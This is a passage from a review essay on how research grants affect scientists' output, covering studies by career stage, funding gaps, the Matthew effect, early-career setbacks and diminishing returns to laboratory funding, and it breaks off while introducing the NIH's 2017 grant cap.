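The Swiss National Science Foundation funds researchers from their first independent post until after retirement age, so its data are better suited to studying the effect of age. Heyard and Hottenrott (2020), in *The Value of Research Funding for Knowledge Creation and Dissemination*, followed 8,282 of its applicants between 2005 and 2019. They tested whether holding a grant in one year predicted a researcher's output the next, controlling for age, sex, field, institution and the average review score of their recent proposals. Researchers leading a funded project published 21 per cent more articles, or about 5.6 a year instead of 4.6.

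The effect varied a good deal with age:

| Outcome | Under 45 | 45 to 65 | Over 65 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Articles per year | Clear gain | Little difference | Clear gain |
| Citations per article | Gain of about 10% | No significant gain | No significant gain |

The effect on preprints, which are papers posted online before peer review, also differed between age groups. But Heyard and Hottenrott found no sign that age changed the effect on news and social media attention, or on two measures that compare a paper's citations with those of other papers in its field. Young grant holders therefore gained more articles and raw citations than mid-career researchers, but didn't gain more on the field-adjusted measures.

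The sizes of the estimated effects are less reliable than their directions. Heyard and Hottenrott put the gain in articles at 78 per cent for the youngest group and 115 per cent for the oldest. These figures are very hard to reconcile with an average gain of 21 per cent, because the researchers' average age was 47, so the under-45s must be a large part of the sample.

Their model also assumes that a researcher's unmeasured ability is unrelated to winning grants, but a good review panel tries to favour more able researchers. As a check, they paired each grant holder with an unsuccessful applicant who had a similar review score and a similar estimated chance of winning. The pattern by age was much the same. This is reassuring, although pairing can only account for differences recorded in the data.

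Heyard and Hottenrott think grants help older researchers keep up their output. But Swiss professors normally retire at about 65, so the unfunded group over that age probably includes many people who have stopped working. That would produce a large gap in output between the funded and unfunded groups even if the grants did nothing for those who kept working.

The small effect in mid-career may have more to do with other funding than with age. Swiss universities get more than 70 per cent of their funding as core budgets that don't depend on project grants, and established professors probably control more of this than younger colleagues do. A professor of 50 who doesn't get a grant may still be able to pay for much of the work. Heyard and Hottenrott had no direct measure of each person's share of the core budget, so they couldn't test this.

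### Graduate students and young group leaders

The NSF's Graduate Research Fellowship supports people at a still earlier stage, paying students for three years of a PhD. Graddy-Reed, Lanahan and D'Agostino (2021), in *Training across the academy*, compared 1,836 winners with 1,842 students who got an honourable mention, which brings recognition but no money. They matched the two groups on field, sex, type of university and whether the student had already published, and followed everyone for ten years after the award.

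The gains were modest. Over those years, winners published about 0.6 more papers on average than they would have without the fellowship, in a sample that averaged 5.3 papers per person over the whole period. Their papers received about 4.5 more citations each, compared with an average of 32. The fellowship also raised the chance of finishing the PhD by 2.5 percentage points. Students who missed out usually worked as research or teaching assistants, so the fellowship mostly replaced one source of income with another that left more time for research.

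The groups may not be well matched. Only 7 per cent of the students had published anything before the award, so two groups with similar records could still have differed a lot in ability. The NSF's reviewers also had references, grades and research statements, which could have shown them those differences.

Graddy-Reed and colleagues also report that the fellowship did not increase the number of papers by top performers. This doesn't show that the best students would do as well without the money, because the study defined top performers as the tenth of students who published most over the whole period, including the years after the award. A student whom the fellowship lifted into the top tenth counts as a top performer, so a comparison within that group misses the lift. Winners were more likely to reach the top tenth: 12 per cent did, against 7 per cent of the runners-up. An earlier study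 by some of the same researchers, limited to the life sciences, avoids this mistake by grouping students by what they had published before the award. In that study, the gain was mainly among students with no earlier publications.

Singapore's National Research Foundation offers young scientists much larger grants, of up to 3 million Singapore dollars over five years. It interviews shortlisted applicants and funds about half of them. *The Effect of Early-Career "Star" Scientist Funding Programs* (Khor, Ko and Theseira, 2016) compared the winners with the unsuccessful finalists, whose publication records were, if anything, slightly better. Winners' output rose by about 10 per cent after two or three years and by more than 20 per cent after four or five.

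Nearly all of the rise in total output came from papers written with the winners' former supervisors. Khor and colleagues found no significant rise in independent papers, and no evidence that winners' papers attracted more citations. The scheme was meant to launch independent scientists, so the rise in total output makes it look more successful than it was. The unsuccessful finalists generally found substantial funding elsewhere, so the study compares a very large grant with an ordinary one.

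### Studies that find no gain in papers

The most recent study in this group, *Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes* (Stavropoulou and Viney, 2026), points the other way. It examined applicants for a first grant as PI from the Medical Research Council (MRC), Britain's largest public funder of medical research. Between 2006 and 2016, 2,030 people, with an average age of 37, applied to the MRC's three early-career schemes. The final board considered 859 of them and funded 408. The study compared those 408 with 406 unsuccessful finalists, excluding 45 others who had won an early-career award from another funder.

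They then gave more weight to the unsuccessful finalists who most resembled the winners in age, sex, ethnicity, institution, clinical background, and earlier publications and funding. After at least five years, the winners had raised much more research income, but they hadn't published more papers or received more citations. In units close to standard deviations, the estimated effect was −0.001 on papers per year (95 per cent confidence interval −0.14 to 0.14) and 0.03 on citations (−0.10 to 0.16).

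The study found no gap in the winners' favour, even though two features of its design should have made the awards look better than they were. Stavropoulou and Viney could not adjust for the quality of the proposals because the MRC's records of review scores were incomplete, and the board presumably chose the better proposals. The study also excluded the 45 finalists who had impressed another funder, and they were probably among the strongest of the losers.

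Among female applicants, however, winners gained 0.16 in citations per year, and 0.16 and 0.19 on the two measures that adjust for field. Men showed none of these gains. Stavropoulou and Viney suggest that the awards' maternity provisions, protected research time and mentoring may explain the difference. Of the 51 award holders they interviewed, 14 of the 24 women had taken maternity leave during the award, while no man mentioned a career break for family reasons.

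The difference between the sexes is not well established, though the story is plausible. A significant effect for women and an insignificant one for men don't alone show that the two effects differ. The estimates for citations are 0.155 for women and −0.053 for men, with standard errors of 0.058 and 0.105. The difference is 0.208, with a standard error of about 0.12, so a gap this large would arise by chance roughly one time in twelve if the true effects were equal. The difference on one of the field-adjusted measures just reaches the usual threshold for significance, but the analysis covered five measures of papers and attention for each sex. Graddy-Reed and colleagues cite conflicting evidence from earlier work on American graduate students, in which men gained from grants and women showed no effect.

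Russian grants for young medical scientists seem to have had no effect either. *The Impact of Funding through the RF President's Grants for Young Scientists* found that winners' article and citation counts grew no faster than rejected applicants', and that winners were no more likely to complete a higher doctoral dissertation. Combining the Russian data with studies from the United States, Germany, Norway and Denmark gave a small positive effect, which the paper attributes to maturation, the tendency of young scientists who already publish a lot to speed up whether or not they win a grant.

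In studies of young researchers, it is especially easy to mistake maturation for an effect of the grant, because their output is still rising. Maturation also made the comparison of ERC winners and losers over time harder to interpret. Among the NSF economists, winners' output instead fell back on average after an unusually good period. A simple comparison of growth can therefore overstate or understate a grant's effect, and which error occurs may depend on the applicants' age.

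*Effects of Government Spending on Research Workforce Development* reports little change in the number of papers each biomedical postdoctoral researcher published after the US government decided in 1997 to increase NIH funding. These researchers did spend longer in postdoctoral posts than researchers in other fields. Because the increase went to a whole field's budget, this isn't evidence about the effect of a personal fellowship, but it does suggest that more money for early-career research can go into keeping people in temporary posts for longer.

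### Why the results might differ

Small samples probably can't explain all of the difference between these results. The F32 gain of 0.86 papers is 0.19 standard deviations, which is above the top of the MRC study's confidence interval. The gain from the American graduate fellowships is about 0.09 standard deviations, well inside that interval. So the MRC study could easily have missed an effect the size of the graduate fellowships' effect, but probably not one the size of the F32's. The comparison is rough, because the studies count papers over different periods and standard deviations differ between samples.

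The F32 and the MRC awards are both biomedical, so field can't explain the contrast between them. It might explain why young economists seem to gain so much, because an economist needs time and a research assistant more than a laboratory. But Heyard and Hottenrott found the smallest gain in articles in the humanities and social sciences (12 per cent, against 15 in the life sciences and 23 in the physical sciences and engineering). The 38 per cent estimate for young economists also comes from a regression that didn't account for review scores, so its size may be due more to the method than to anything special about economics.

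The type of award seems a better explanation. An F32 fellow joins an existing laboratory and can start producing papers fairly soon. Many MRC winners have to set up their own group, which means recruiting and training people and no longer appearing on every paper from their old laboratory. Their total output could stay level while they move from helping with other people's projects to leading new ones.

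The best test of this would be to count the papers on which the winner is the last author, who in biomedicine is usually the head of the group. Stavropoulou and Viney collected this information, but their main tables don't include an estimate for it. The Singapore result is a reason not to assume that the shift takes place, because winners there had every chance to become independent but gained mainly from working with their old supervisors.

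These studies also don't all address the same claim. The MRC, Russian, Singaporean and graduate-fellowship samples contain no established researchers, so they can show whether young researchers gain but not whether they gain more than senior ones. Only the samples of NSF economists, R01 applicants and Swiss researchers allow a comparison between ages under one funder. In all three, young researchers gained more papers than those in mid-career. But the data included only part of each applicant's other funding, and young researchers usually have less of it.

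## What happens to researchers who have no other grant?

Young researchers may gain more from a grant because they have less other funding. A researcher who loses one of three grants will probably drop a project, and with it a few papers, or hire one fewer postdoc. A researcher who loses their only grant may have to let all their staff go, and may leave research for good. If they leave, all the papers they would have written afterwards are lost.

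A grant can therefore raise output in two ways. Let q₁ be the number of papers a researcher would write with the grant and q₀ the number without it, in both cases if they stay in research. Let s₁ and s₀ be the chances that they stay, with and without the grant. Then

gain = s₀(q₁ − q₀) + (s₁ − s₀)q₁

A grant can add work by people who would have stayed in research anyway, and work by people who stay because of the grant. Suppose a professor with several grants is certain to stay and writes 21 papers in ten years with one more grant and 20 without it. A new researcher would write 8 papers with a first grant and 7 without if they stayed, but has a 90 per cent chance of staying with the grant and only 70 per cent without. The grant adds one paper for the professor and an average of 0.7 × 1 + 0.2 × 8 = 2.3 papers for the new researcher, 1.6 of them from the higher chance of staying. A study that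 followed only the people still in research would put both gains at one paper.

For a whole field, a departure costs less than this, because the university can give the post to somebody else.

### When the only grant arrives late

An R01 usually runs for four or five years, after which the PI has to compete for renewal, and even a successful renewal can arrive late. In *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps*, Tham, Staudt and colleagues (2024) studied R01s that expired between 2005 and 2018 and that the NIH renewed. About a fifth had a gap of more than 30 days, and the median length of those gaps was 88 days. The researchers used university payroll records to identify who had worked in each laboratory in the year before the grant expired, and tax records to find out what happened to them afterwards. They compared the change in employment between laboratories with and without a gap.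 A gap had no effect on jobs in laboratories with another grant, but laboratories with only one R01 lost people.

| Group | Change in share with no US job after a gap (percentage points) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| One R01: everyone | +3.0 | 1.2 |
| One R01: postdocs and graduate students | +6.1 | 2.4 |
| One R01: faculty | +0.3 | 1.5 |
| One R01: other staff and undergraduates | +2.6 | 1.5 |
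| Several R01s: everyone | −0.9 | 0.9 |

The figures cover about 4,200 people in 600 laboratories with one R01 and 13,500 people in 1,200 laboratories with several. Judging by the standard errors, chance alone would produce a difference this large between the two kinds of laboratory less than 1 per cent of the time. The average single-R01 laboratory had about eight people, so a funding gap pushed roughly one extra person out of US employment for every four laboratories.

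*Science, Interrupted* (Tham, 2020) found that laboratories with a funding gap cut their spending by more than 20 per cent in an average month over a two-year period, and by more than 90 per cent at the lowest point. Most of the cut was to payroll, and laboratories whose principal investigator had other grants cut less.

Some of the people who disappeared from the US tax records may have carried on with research abroad. About half of the increase in disappearances was people the 2020 census did not find in the country. But among postdocs and graduate students, nearly all of the increase was people who published nothing in a given year, though this is a loose measure of leaving science, since many active researchers have a year without a paper. Those who kept working in the United States didn't generally move to better jobs either, as they earned about 20 per cent less than similar people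 from laboratories without a gap.

The estimate seems unlikely to reflect only that weaker laboratories are both slower to win renewal and more likely to lose people, although the study had no review scores. Some delays come from Congress passing the budget late, which has nothing to do with the laboratory's quality, but others come from a PI having to revise and resubmit. When Tham and colleagues controlled for the number of resubmissions, the estimate changed only from 3.0 to 3.2 points. The single-R01 laboratories with a gap had also been publishing more than the others, at 12.4 papers a year against 9.1.

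The NIH eventually renewed all these grants, so the study measures the effect of a delay. It leaves out PIs who lost their only R01 permanently, whose laboratories presumably fared worse. The NIH turns down about 80 per cent of renewal applications in a given year. Gaps of more than 90 days did no more damage than shorter ones, which suggests that much of the harm comes from not knowing whether the grant will be renewed. Of the six PIs whom Tham and colleagues interviewed, one had to warn staff six months ahead if their funding was not secure, and another lost a technician who found a new job before the money arrived.

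Universities can lend money to cover a gap, but the PIs thought such help was usually too small to save jobs. In the American Physiological Society's *The breaking point*, Jeremy Berg, a former NIH institute director, points out that a university with a hundred laboratories can fairly easily rescue five, but is less able to help when more need money at once.

The faculty in these laboratories mostly kept their jobs. Losing their only grant for a while seems to mean that they run a smaller laboratory and their trainees stop. But the estimate for faculty is too imprecise to rule out an effect of three percentage points.

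### Who applies again after losing

Applicants for a first grant have less job security than faculty, so a refusal might be more likely to end their research. *The Matthew effect in science funding* (Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt, 2018) studied the main source of grants for young researchers in the Netherlands. The scheme offers Veni grants of €250,000 to recent PhDs and Vidi grants of up to €800,000 to mid-career researchers. Committees rank the applicants and fund those above a strict cut-off. The study compared the two lowest-ranked Veni winners in each competition with the two highest-ranked losers.

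Twenty-six per cent of the narrow winners went on to win a Vidi, against 10 per cent of the narrow losers. After eight years the winners had received about €180,000 more than the losers from the Vidi and three other large Dutch and European schemes, not counting the Veni itself. They were also more likely to be full professors 10 to 16 years after the competition, at 28 per cent against 19 per cent.

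Part of the gap arose because fewer of the narrow losers ever applied for a Vidi, 40 per cent compared with 59 per cent of the narrow winners. Among those who did apply, about 25 per cent of losers (10 ÷ 40) and 44 per cent of winners (26 ÷ 59) succeeded. If the losers had applied as often as the winners but succeeded at their own rate, about 15 per cent of them would have won a Vidi, closing 5 points of the 16-point gap. If the extra applications had succeeded at the winners' rate, they would have closed 8 points. The missing applications therefore account for between 30 and 50 per cent of the gap, assuming that the people who didn't apply would have done as well as those who did.

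The rest comes from the higher success rate of former winners. The Veni may have impressed reviewers, or it may have given winners the time to write a better proposal. Bol and colleagues couldn't separate these explanations, but they found no sign that the grant improved winners' publication records. Papers, citations and h-index (a measure that combines the two) showed no jump at the cut-off.

Unsuccessful applicants who didn't reapply were no more likely to have left academia or moved abroad. A refusal reduced their later funding and perhaps their chance of becoming a professor, but it did not visibly reduce s or q in the equation above. The Matthew effect is also largely a transfer between researchers. Awarding a Veni doesn't enlarge the budget for the next Vidi competition, so when a former Veni winner gets a Vidi, another applicant misses out on it.

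### The losers who stayed at the NIH

*Early-career setback and future career impact* (Wang, Jones and Wang, 2019), a well-known American study, seems to suggest the opposite. It compared 561 R01 applicants who scored just inside the cut-off with 623 who scored just outside it. All applied between 1990 and 2005, and had first applied to the NIH within the previous three years. The grants averaged $1.3 million, and the two groups had been alike on ten measures, including earlier papers and citations.

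By the cut-off method, narrowly missing out on one grant raised a researcher's chance of disappearing permanently from the NIH's records over the next ten years by about 12.6 percentage points. Those who disappeared neither applied for nor held an NIH grant, but some may have moved to a company or taken a job on a colleague's grant.

But papers by the losers who stayed were more likely to be highly cited than papers by the winners who stayed. Wang and colleagues call a paper a hit if it is among the 5 per cent most cited in its field and year. In the first five years, 16.1 per cent of the losers' papers were hits, against 13.3 per cent of the winners', and the two groups published about the same number of papers per person. The cut-off method gives a larger effect, a rise of 6.1 percentage points in the chance that a paper is a hit, but its p-value of 0.041 is only just below the usual 0.05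 threshold. The losers each had $270,000 less NIH money than the winners over the first five years.

Even taken at face value, this doesn't mean that a funder would get better science by refusing people. Suppose 80 out of 100 narrow winners and 67 out of 100 narrow losers stay, and everyone who stays writes 20 papers. At the hit rates above, the winners would produce 213 hits and the losers 216, so the losers' higher hit rate would roughly make up for having fewer people. Wang and colleagues warn against putting obstacles in the way of young scientists.

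Wang and colleagues think that being refused a grant may have taught researchers something or made them work harder. Another explanation is that the weaker ones left. If a refusal drives out less able and less determined researchers, the average quality of those who remain goes up even if nobody improves.

Wang and colleagues tried to rule this out in several ways. The losers who stayed had no better records before applying than the winners who stayed. In both groups, the people who left had weaker records than those who remained. Wang and colleagues then removed the winners with the fewest hits and the most papers until the same share of each group was left. This "conservative removal" was designed to favor the winners, but the losers still did better. The result also held when the comparison included everyone who was still publishing, whether or not they had any dealings with the NIH.

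It is less clear what the losers did differently. They did not write more novel papers, find more eminent co-authors or move to other universities more often than the winners. There was weak evidence that they turned to fashionable topics, but this didn't account for the gap. Effort and determination remain possible explanations, but the data don't record them.

### An improvement that may come from who reapplies

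*The Matthew effect and early-career setbacks in research funding* (Traag, Brady and colleagues, 2025) tested both findings on 109,624 applications to 14 programmes. Six funders in Canada, Austria, Luxembourg and Britain provided the data through the Research on Research Institute (RoRI), which studies how funding works. The journal *eLife* has published the study with its reviewers' comments, but Traag and colleagues have not yet revised it in response.

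The Matthew effect appears again, but it is much smaller than in the Netherlands. Among all early-career applicants, 26 per cent of winners later won another grant from the same funder, compared with 15 per cent of losers. Among applicants close to the cut-off, the figures were 20 and 18 per cent, and the analysis gives about a 9 per cent probability that the true difference favours the losers.

Traag and colleagues also fitted a model to all the applicants, using citations and review scores to estimate each person's quality. For an applicant of average quality, the chance of applying again within five years was 36 per cent after winning and 29 per cent after losing. Reviewers did not give former winners clearly higher scores. The effect therefore seems to arise mainly because winners are more likely to apply again, as was partly the case in the Dutch scheme. This conclusion depends on how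 well citations and scores capture quality.

*Largest study of its kind shows that the ‘Matthew effect’ in science*, RoRI's announcement of the results, slightly overstates them by reporting the effect at all six funders. At Canada's health research agency, narrow winners were less likely than narrow losers to win later funding (38 per cent against 50), and at the Austrian fund winners in general were less likely to do so than losers (16 per cent against 23). In Luxembourg, by contrast, 46 per cent of narrow winners won later funding, against 14 per cent of narrow losers. Much of this variation may be noise, because each funder had few narrow cases. But the Canadian agency also gives bridge grants to some applicants who just miss, which might help them compete for later funding.

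The benefit of an early setback also reappears, but it is not robust. Among people who applied again five years later, narrow losers had written papers with 6.35 times their field's average number of citations, compared with 3.90 times for narrow winners. Of the individual funders, only the Austrian one showed a significant difference. With a ten-year interval, the benefit disappeared at every funder. When Traag and colleagues included the people who never applied again, narrow winners and losers had almost the same citation rate after the first decision.

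They suspect that the apparent benefit comes from who reapplies. Suppose there are ten narrow winners and ten narrow losers, and the grant makes no difference to their work. In each group, four people happen to have a good five years and average 20 citations a paper, while the other six average 10. The losers apply again only if they had a good five years, while half of the winners apply again regardless of how they did.

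| | Winners | Losers |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 4 good, 6 ordinary: average 14 | 4 good, 6 ordinary: average 14 |
| Those who apply again | 2 good, 3 ordinary: average 14 | 4 good: average 20 |
| After removing the weakest winner | 2 good, 2 ordinary: average 15 | 4 good: average 20 |

Comparing only the people who applied again makes losing appear to add six citations per paper. Conservative removal barely corrects this, because deleting one ordinary winner to make the groups the same size still leaves a gap of five citations.

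The removal fails in this example because two of the successful winners didn't apply again. If all four had reapplied, along with one ordinary winner, deleting the ordinary one would have left both groups at 20 and correctly shown no effect. Conservative removal is a sound precaution as long as everyone who would carry on after losing would also carry on after winning. Exceptions are easy to think of with the six funders, because their data don't show when a successful winner takes the next project to a different funder. Biomedical researchers in the United States have few alternatives to the NIH, and Wang and colleagues followed them for ten years. The artefact is therefore a good explanation of the RoRI results but a less certain one of the American results. Traag and colleagues had only averages for each applicant's papers, so they couldn't test for the artefact person by person.

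### How much of this concerns people with no other money?

A young Dutch researcher who doesn't win a Veni grant may still have a university salary or work on a professor's grant. Bol and colleagues tracked money from only four later schemes, and Traag and colleagues had data on only one funder at a time. Any conclusion from these two studies about otherwise unfunded researchers is therefore inferred from career stage.

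Tham and colleagues sorted laboratories by the grants they held, so their study is the most direct evidence that a sole grant matters more. But the laboratories with a single R01 had been receiving about $500,000 a year from the NIH, and some also held smaller grants. They depended on one grant, so their situation differed from that of researchers with none.

Wang and colleagues repeated their analysis for applicants who held no NIH grant when they applied. Among those who stayed, the rejected applicants again wrote more highly cited papers than the winners, and after conservative removal the gap was wider than in the full sample. Rejection therefore does not appear to have harmed the quality of their work. However, the comparison excludes people who left, and having to leave is the main risk for someone with no other grant.

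The closest thing to a direct test comes from the end of the Soviet Union, when government money for science collapsed and many researchers of all ages had little else to live on. Wang and colleagues summarise a study by Ina Ganguli of a grant programme for these scientists. The grants made recipients significantly less likely to leave research and raised their output. This supports the idea that a grant helps most when a researcher has no other money, but a young academic in a rich country who misses a grant is rarely that desperate.

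None of these studies compares the effect of the same grant on researchers of the same age with and without other funding, and none looks separately at established professors who have permanently lost their last grant. Evidence from the American funding gaps suggests that these professors would keep their jobs and lose their staff, but this extrapolates from gaps that mostly lasted a few months.

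## Does each further grant add less as a laboratory's funding grows?

Some laboratories hold three, four or more grants at once. If the fourth adds much less than the first, a funder would get more research by giving it to somebody else. Since about 2010, several research groups have looked for this pattern by plotting scientists' output against their funding and fitting a curve.

### Output that levels off and output that falls

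As a laboratory's funding grows, its output may keep rising but more slowly, or it may eventually fall. In the first case, more money still brings more papers, but fewer per dollar, so a funder should move the money only if somebody else would do more with it. In the second, perhaps because the head of the laboratory can no longer keep track of everyone in it, extra money reduces output, and the funder would get more papers by taking the money back, even if it left that money unspent. People often call both patterns "diminishing returns", which has caused a lot of confusion.

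Most of the studies fit the equation

papers = a × F^b

where F is funding, a is a constant and b is the elasticity. If b is 1, doubling the funding doubles the output. If b is between 0 and 1, output rises by less than that, and it falls only if b is negative. Suppose b is 0.5 and a laboratory with $400,000 a year publishes 8 papers.

| Funding per year | Papers | Papers per $100,000 | Extra papers per extra $100,000 since the row above |
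|---|---|---|---|
| $400,000 | 8.0 | 2.0 | – |
| $800,000 | 11.3 | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| $1,600,000 | 16.0 | 1.0 | 0.6 |

The second $400,000 adds only 3.3 papers. By the same equation, an equally able researcher with no other funding would have used it to write 8.

But the equation assumes that a researcher with no funding publishes nothing, and most professors publish something. Suppose a professor publishes 10 papers with no staff, and each member of staff adds 2. A professor with five staff publishes 20 papers, and one with ten staff publishes 30. Doubling the staff raises output by only half, which gives an elasticity of about 0.6, yet the tenth person adds as many papers as the first. Moving staff from a large group to a small one wouldn't change the total number of papers. An elasticity below one therefore doesn't prove that each further grant adds less.

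### Curves from three countries

In 2010, Jeremy Berg, then director of the National Institute of General Medical Sciences (NIGMS), part of the NIH, compared the NIH funding that his institute's grant-holders received in 2006 with the papers they published from 2007 to mid-2010. *Research groups* (Cook, Grange and Eyre-Walker, 2015) reports that the number of papers rose with funding up to about $750,000 a year and then fell, as did the median impact factor, a measure of how often other papers cite a journal's articles. It adds that Berg gave no statistical evidence for the peak. Berg himself wrote more cautiously, in a second post for NIGMS (2010), that output seemed to reach a plateau and varied widely at every level of funding. *Publication Outcome of Public Funding in Science* gives his correlation between funding and papers as 0.14, which means that funding accounted for about 2 per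 cent of the variation.

Berg also found that researchers with one NIH grant published a median of 11.5 papers and those with two published a median of 23.5, so the gain shrank only from the third grant. But *The NIH must reduce disparities in funding* (Wahls, 2018) reports a later NIGMS analysis in which output tapered off above $300,000 a year in direct costs, which exclude the university's overheads. An R01 pays about $200,000 a year in direct costs, so on this evidence even a second R01 would add less than the first.

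Fortin and Currie (2013), in *Big Science vs. Little Science*, studied 374 university researchers in animal biology, chemistry and ecology who won grants from Canada's Natural Sciences and Engineering Research Council (NSERC) in 2002. They found no plateau in output, although these grants were far smaller than $750,000 a year. The elasticity of papers to funding was about 0.4 in animal biology and ecology and 0.84 in chemistry. They also estimated elasticities in each field for total citations, citations to each researcher's best paper, and the number of highly cited papers. Seven of the twelve elasticities were significantly below one, which means output rose less than in proportion to funding. The other five were consistent with a proportional rise.

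Fortin and Currie conclude that many small grants produce more than a few large ones, and say that this remains true when they leave out the smallest grants. Their figures for papers don't support the second claim. Leaving out animal biologists with less than about $25,000 a year raised the elasticity of papers with respect to funding from 0.40 to 0.98. Among chemists with more than about $16,000, it was 1.12. They had too little data to be sure that the slope changed, but these estimates don't suggest that returns diminish above those levels.

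Fortin and Currie have a better argument for splitting the money when a funder wants breakthroughs. The best paper by a researcher with twice the average funding would attract about 58 per cent more citations than the best paper by a researcher with average funding. But for the same money, the funder could support two researchers with average funding and count the more cited of their best papers. Output varies so much between researchers with equal funding that, by Fortin and Currie's estimate, the well-funded researcher's best paper would get 14 per cent fewer citations than the better of those two.

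Cook and colleagues measured laboratories by people instead of money. They emailed 2,849 British biologists who ran research groups, and 398 replied and had been at the same university for five years. Their groups averaged 7.3 members, including the PI, and had published 22 papers in those five years. The elasticity of papers to group size was 0.57, but a straight line fitted the raw numbers as well as a curve did:

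papers in five years = 10.1 + 1.9 × members other than the PI

People did not appear to become less productive in larger groups. Larger groups published fewer papers per head because the PI's ten or so papers were averaged over more people.

Cook and colleagues still recommend paying for more PIs instead of larger groups, unless a postdoc or student costs less than about a fifth as much as a PI, because in their equation another member adds 19 per cent as many papers as a PI (1.9 ÷ 10.1). This is sensible advice for a government that pays for everything, but less useful to a funder whose grants pay for staff while the university pays the PI. The PI's ten papers would then appear with or without the grant, and another postdoc would add about two papers in a group of any size. For such a funder, the argument for spreading grants depends on PIs who would otherwise have to stop doing research.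 Cook and colleagues also warn that recruiting more PIs would probably lower their average quality.

### A peak that people misread

*Marginal Returns and Levels of Research Grant Support among Scientists*, by Lauer, Roychowdhury and three colleagues, all at the NIH, extended the analysis to scientists across the whole agency. It measured output by citations relative to other papers in the same field. The marginal return, or the amount that one more dollar adds, peaks at about $400,000 a year in total costs. Wahls calls this a "sweet spot" and says productivity peaks there, but output continues to rise beyond it. By his own account, an extra dollar at $800,000 still adds 25 to 40 per cent as much as one at $400,000. An extra dollar at $200,000 also adds less than one at $400,000, perhaps because the laboratory has too few people to work well.

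Even if the marginal return peaks at $400,000, the best size for a laboratory may be larger. Suppose the first $200,000 adds 2 papers, the second 6, the third 5 and the fourth 2. The marginal return is highest for the second $200,000, but a funder with $1.2 million would get 24 papers from three laboratories with $400,000 each and 26 from two with $600,000 each. The first $200,000 in every new laboratory adds only 2 papers, so the funder does better to go somewhat past the peak before starting another. This is true of any curve on which the marginal return rises and then falls, though how far past the peak to go depends on the curve's shape.

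On Calling Bullshit, a website about misleading uses of data, Carl Bergstrom and Jevin West argue that plotting the NIH data on logarithmic axes led to wrong conclusions about decreasing returns. Equal distances on such axes represent equal percentage changes, not equal sums of money. A line can therefore flatten on the graph even while each extra dollar adds more than the last.

### Why the curves may not show the effect of money

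These curves compare different people, and differences other than funding, such as the cost of their work, can change the curves' shape. Suppose a mouse laboratory needs $250,000 for each paper and a computational laboratory needs $100,000. With $750,000 and $300,000 a year respectively, both publish three papers. A line through the two points is flat, even though each laboratory could publish a further paper for the same amount as each earlier one. Wahls reports that Lauer and colleagues found the same pattern within each NIH institute, and when they separated research on humans from other research. Differences in cost are therefore unlikely to explain all of the pattern, although costs also vary a lot within an institute.

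Large budgets also look less productive than they are because a laboratory that has just won a large grant has not yet had time to publish the resulting papers.

Missing data on other funding can have the same effect. Fortin and Currie had no information on some of their researchers' other grants. They argue that this would change their conclusions only if people who did well at NSERC did badly elsewhere, but equal funding from elsewhere can also make returns appear to diminish. Suppose everyone receives $100,000 a year from other sources, and papers rise in exact proportion to total funding. A researcher whose NSERC grant is $60,000 instead of $30,000 has 23 per cent more money in total and publishes 23 per cent more papers. Since the NSERC grant is twice as large, the estimated elasticity would be 0.3 even though returns do not diminish.

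Selection bias works in the opposite direction. If funders give more money to better scientists, the curve becomes steeper, which can hide diminishing returns. With biases in both directions, nobody can tell from the curve alone whether it is too steep or too flat.

A better approach is to follow the same laboratory as its funding changes, which removes the effect of fixed differences in ability or field. In a simple version of this, Fortin and Currie found that researchers whose NSERC funding rose between 2002–05 and 2006–09 did not publish more on average, and that their earlier output best predicted their later output. This suggests that the money made little difference, although increases late in the second period had little time to produce papers.

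*The ripple effects of funding on researchers and output* (Sattari, Bae and colleagues, 2022) used much more data. The team identified everyone who worked on NIH grants in 10,202 laboratories from the payroll records of 72 American campuses, then collected those people's publications. For each year, they compared a laboratory's papers with its NIH funding in the three years before and the three years after. Across laboratories, papers were strongly related to later funding and only weakly related to earlier funding. One would expect this if funders reward past success, and it is a serious problem for all the simple curves. The British study is especially vulnerable, because Cook and colleagues counted each group's members at the end of the five years in which the group published its papers.

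When Sattari and colleagues compared each laboratory with itself over time, most of the link with later funding disappeared. An additional $100,000 led to about 0.8 more papers, over half of them in the third year. That is about 3 per cent more papers for the average laboratory, which had $362,000 a year from the NIH. Since $100,000 is 28 per cent of that budget, the elasticity is about 0.11. (Sattari and colleagues call the 3 per cent itself an elasticity, which makes the response look weaker than it is.)

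Even the estimate of 0.11 probably understates the money's effect. Sattari and colleagues counted every paper by anyone who had worked on the PI's grants, including papers from other jobs, and many of these had nothing to do with the laboratory's funding. They also assumed that each $100,000 adds the same number of papers in a small laboratory as in a large one, so their main estimate can't show whether returns diminish. They accept that the estimate may instead be too high if the NIH can tell which laboratories are about to improve.

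The gain is far larger than the R01 estimate of 0.85 papers for $1.7 million, largely because the PI was not an author on most of the additional papers. Sattari and colleagues also found that more experienced PIs gained more from extra money, contrary to what one would expect from the usual summary of this research. That estimate is noisy, but it is a reason not to assume that a senior researcher's large laboratory has no good use for another grant.

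### More papers in less prestigious journals

*Publication Outcome of Public Funding in Science* also follows the same people over time. It covers 240 PIs in science and engineering at a small, highly selective American university between 2000 and 2010, and counts the papers they wrote with doctoral students or postdocs on their grants. The elasticity of papers to funding is 0.44 when comparing different PIs and 0.33 when comparing each PI with their own record in other years. One would expect the second figure to be lower if differences in ability inflate the first.

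PIs with more money publish in journals with higher impact factors, but when the same PI gets more money, the average impact factor of their journals falls, with an elasticity of −0.11. Doubling a PI's funding would therefore bring about 26 per cent more papers, in journals whose impact factor was about 7 per cent lower. Together, these changes would raise total output weighted by impact factor by about 17 per cent. The study found no funding level, up to $2 million a year, at which more money reduced the number of papers.

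The number of grants that make up a PI's funding may also matter. In a simulation based on these estimates, a PI with $500,000 a year publishes 2.9 papers a year if the money comes from two equal grants and 4.5 if it comes from five. The average impact factor, however, falls from about 1.3 to 1.0. A likely reason is that every funder wants at least one paper from its grant, so a PI with five grants has to split the work into more papers.

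The study estimates the effect of money by assuming that the number of grants a PI holds affects a grant's output only through the amounts of money involved, and this result depends heavily on that assumption. But the study also says that extra grants bring extra proposals and reports, and it cites a survey in which federally funded academics spent 42 per cent of their research time on administration. The assumption fails if five small grants mean more paperwork than one large grant.

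### The NIH's 2017 plan

The NIH has been wary of very large laboratories for some time. By 2015, it required a special review of applications from PIs with more than $1 million in NIH funding (Lorsch 2015, *Give Input on Strategies for Optimizing the Impact and Sustainability*). In May 2017, it announced a limit that would have prevented any researcher from holding more than the equivalent of three R01s, measured by the Grant Support Index, which gave each type of grant a number of points.

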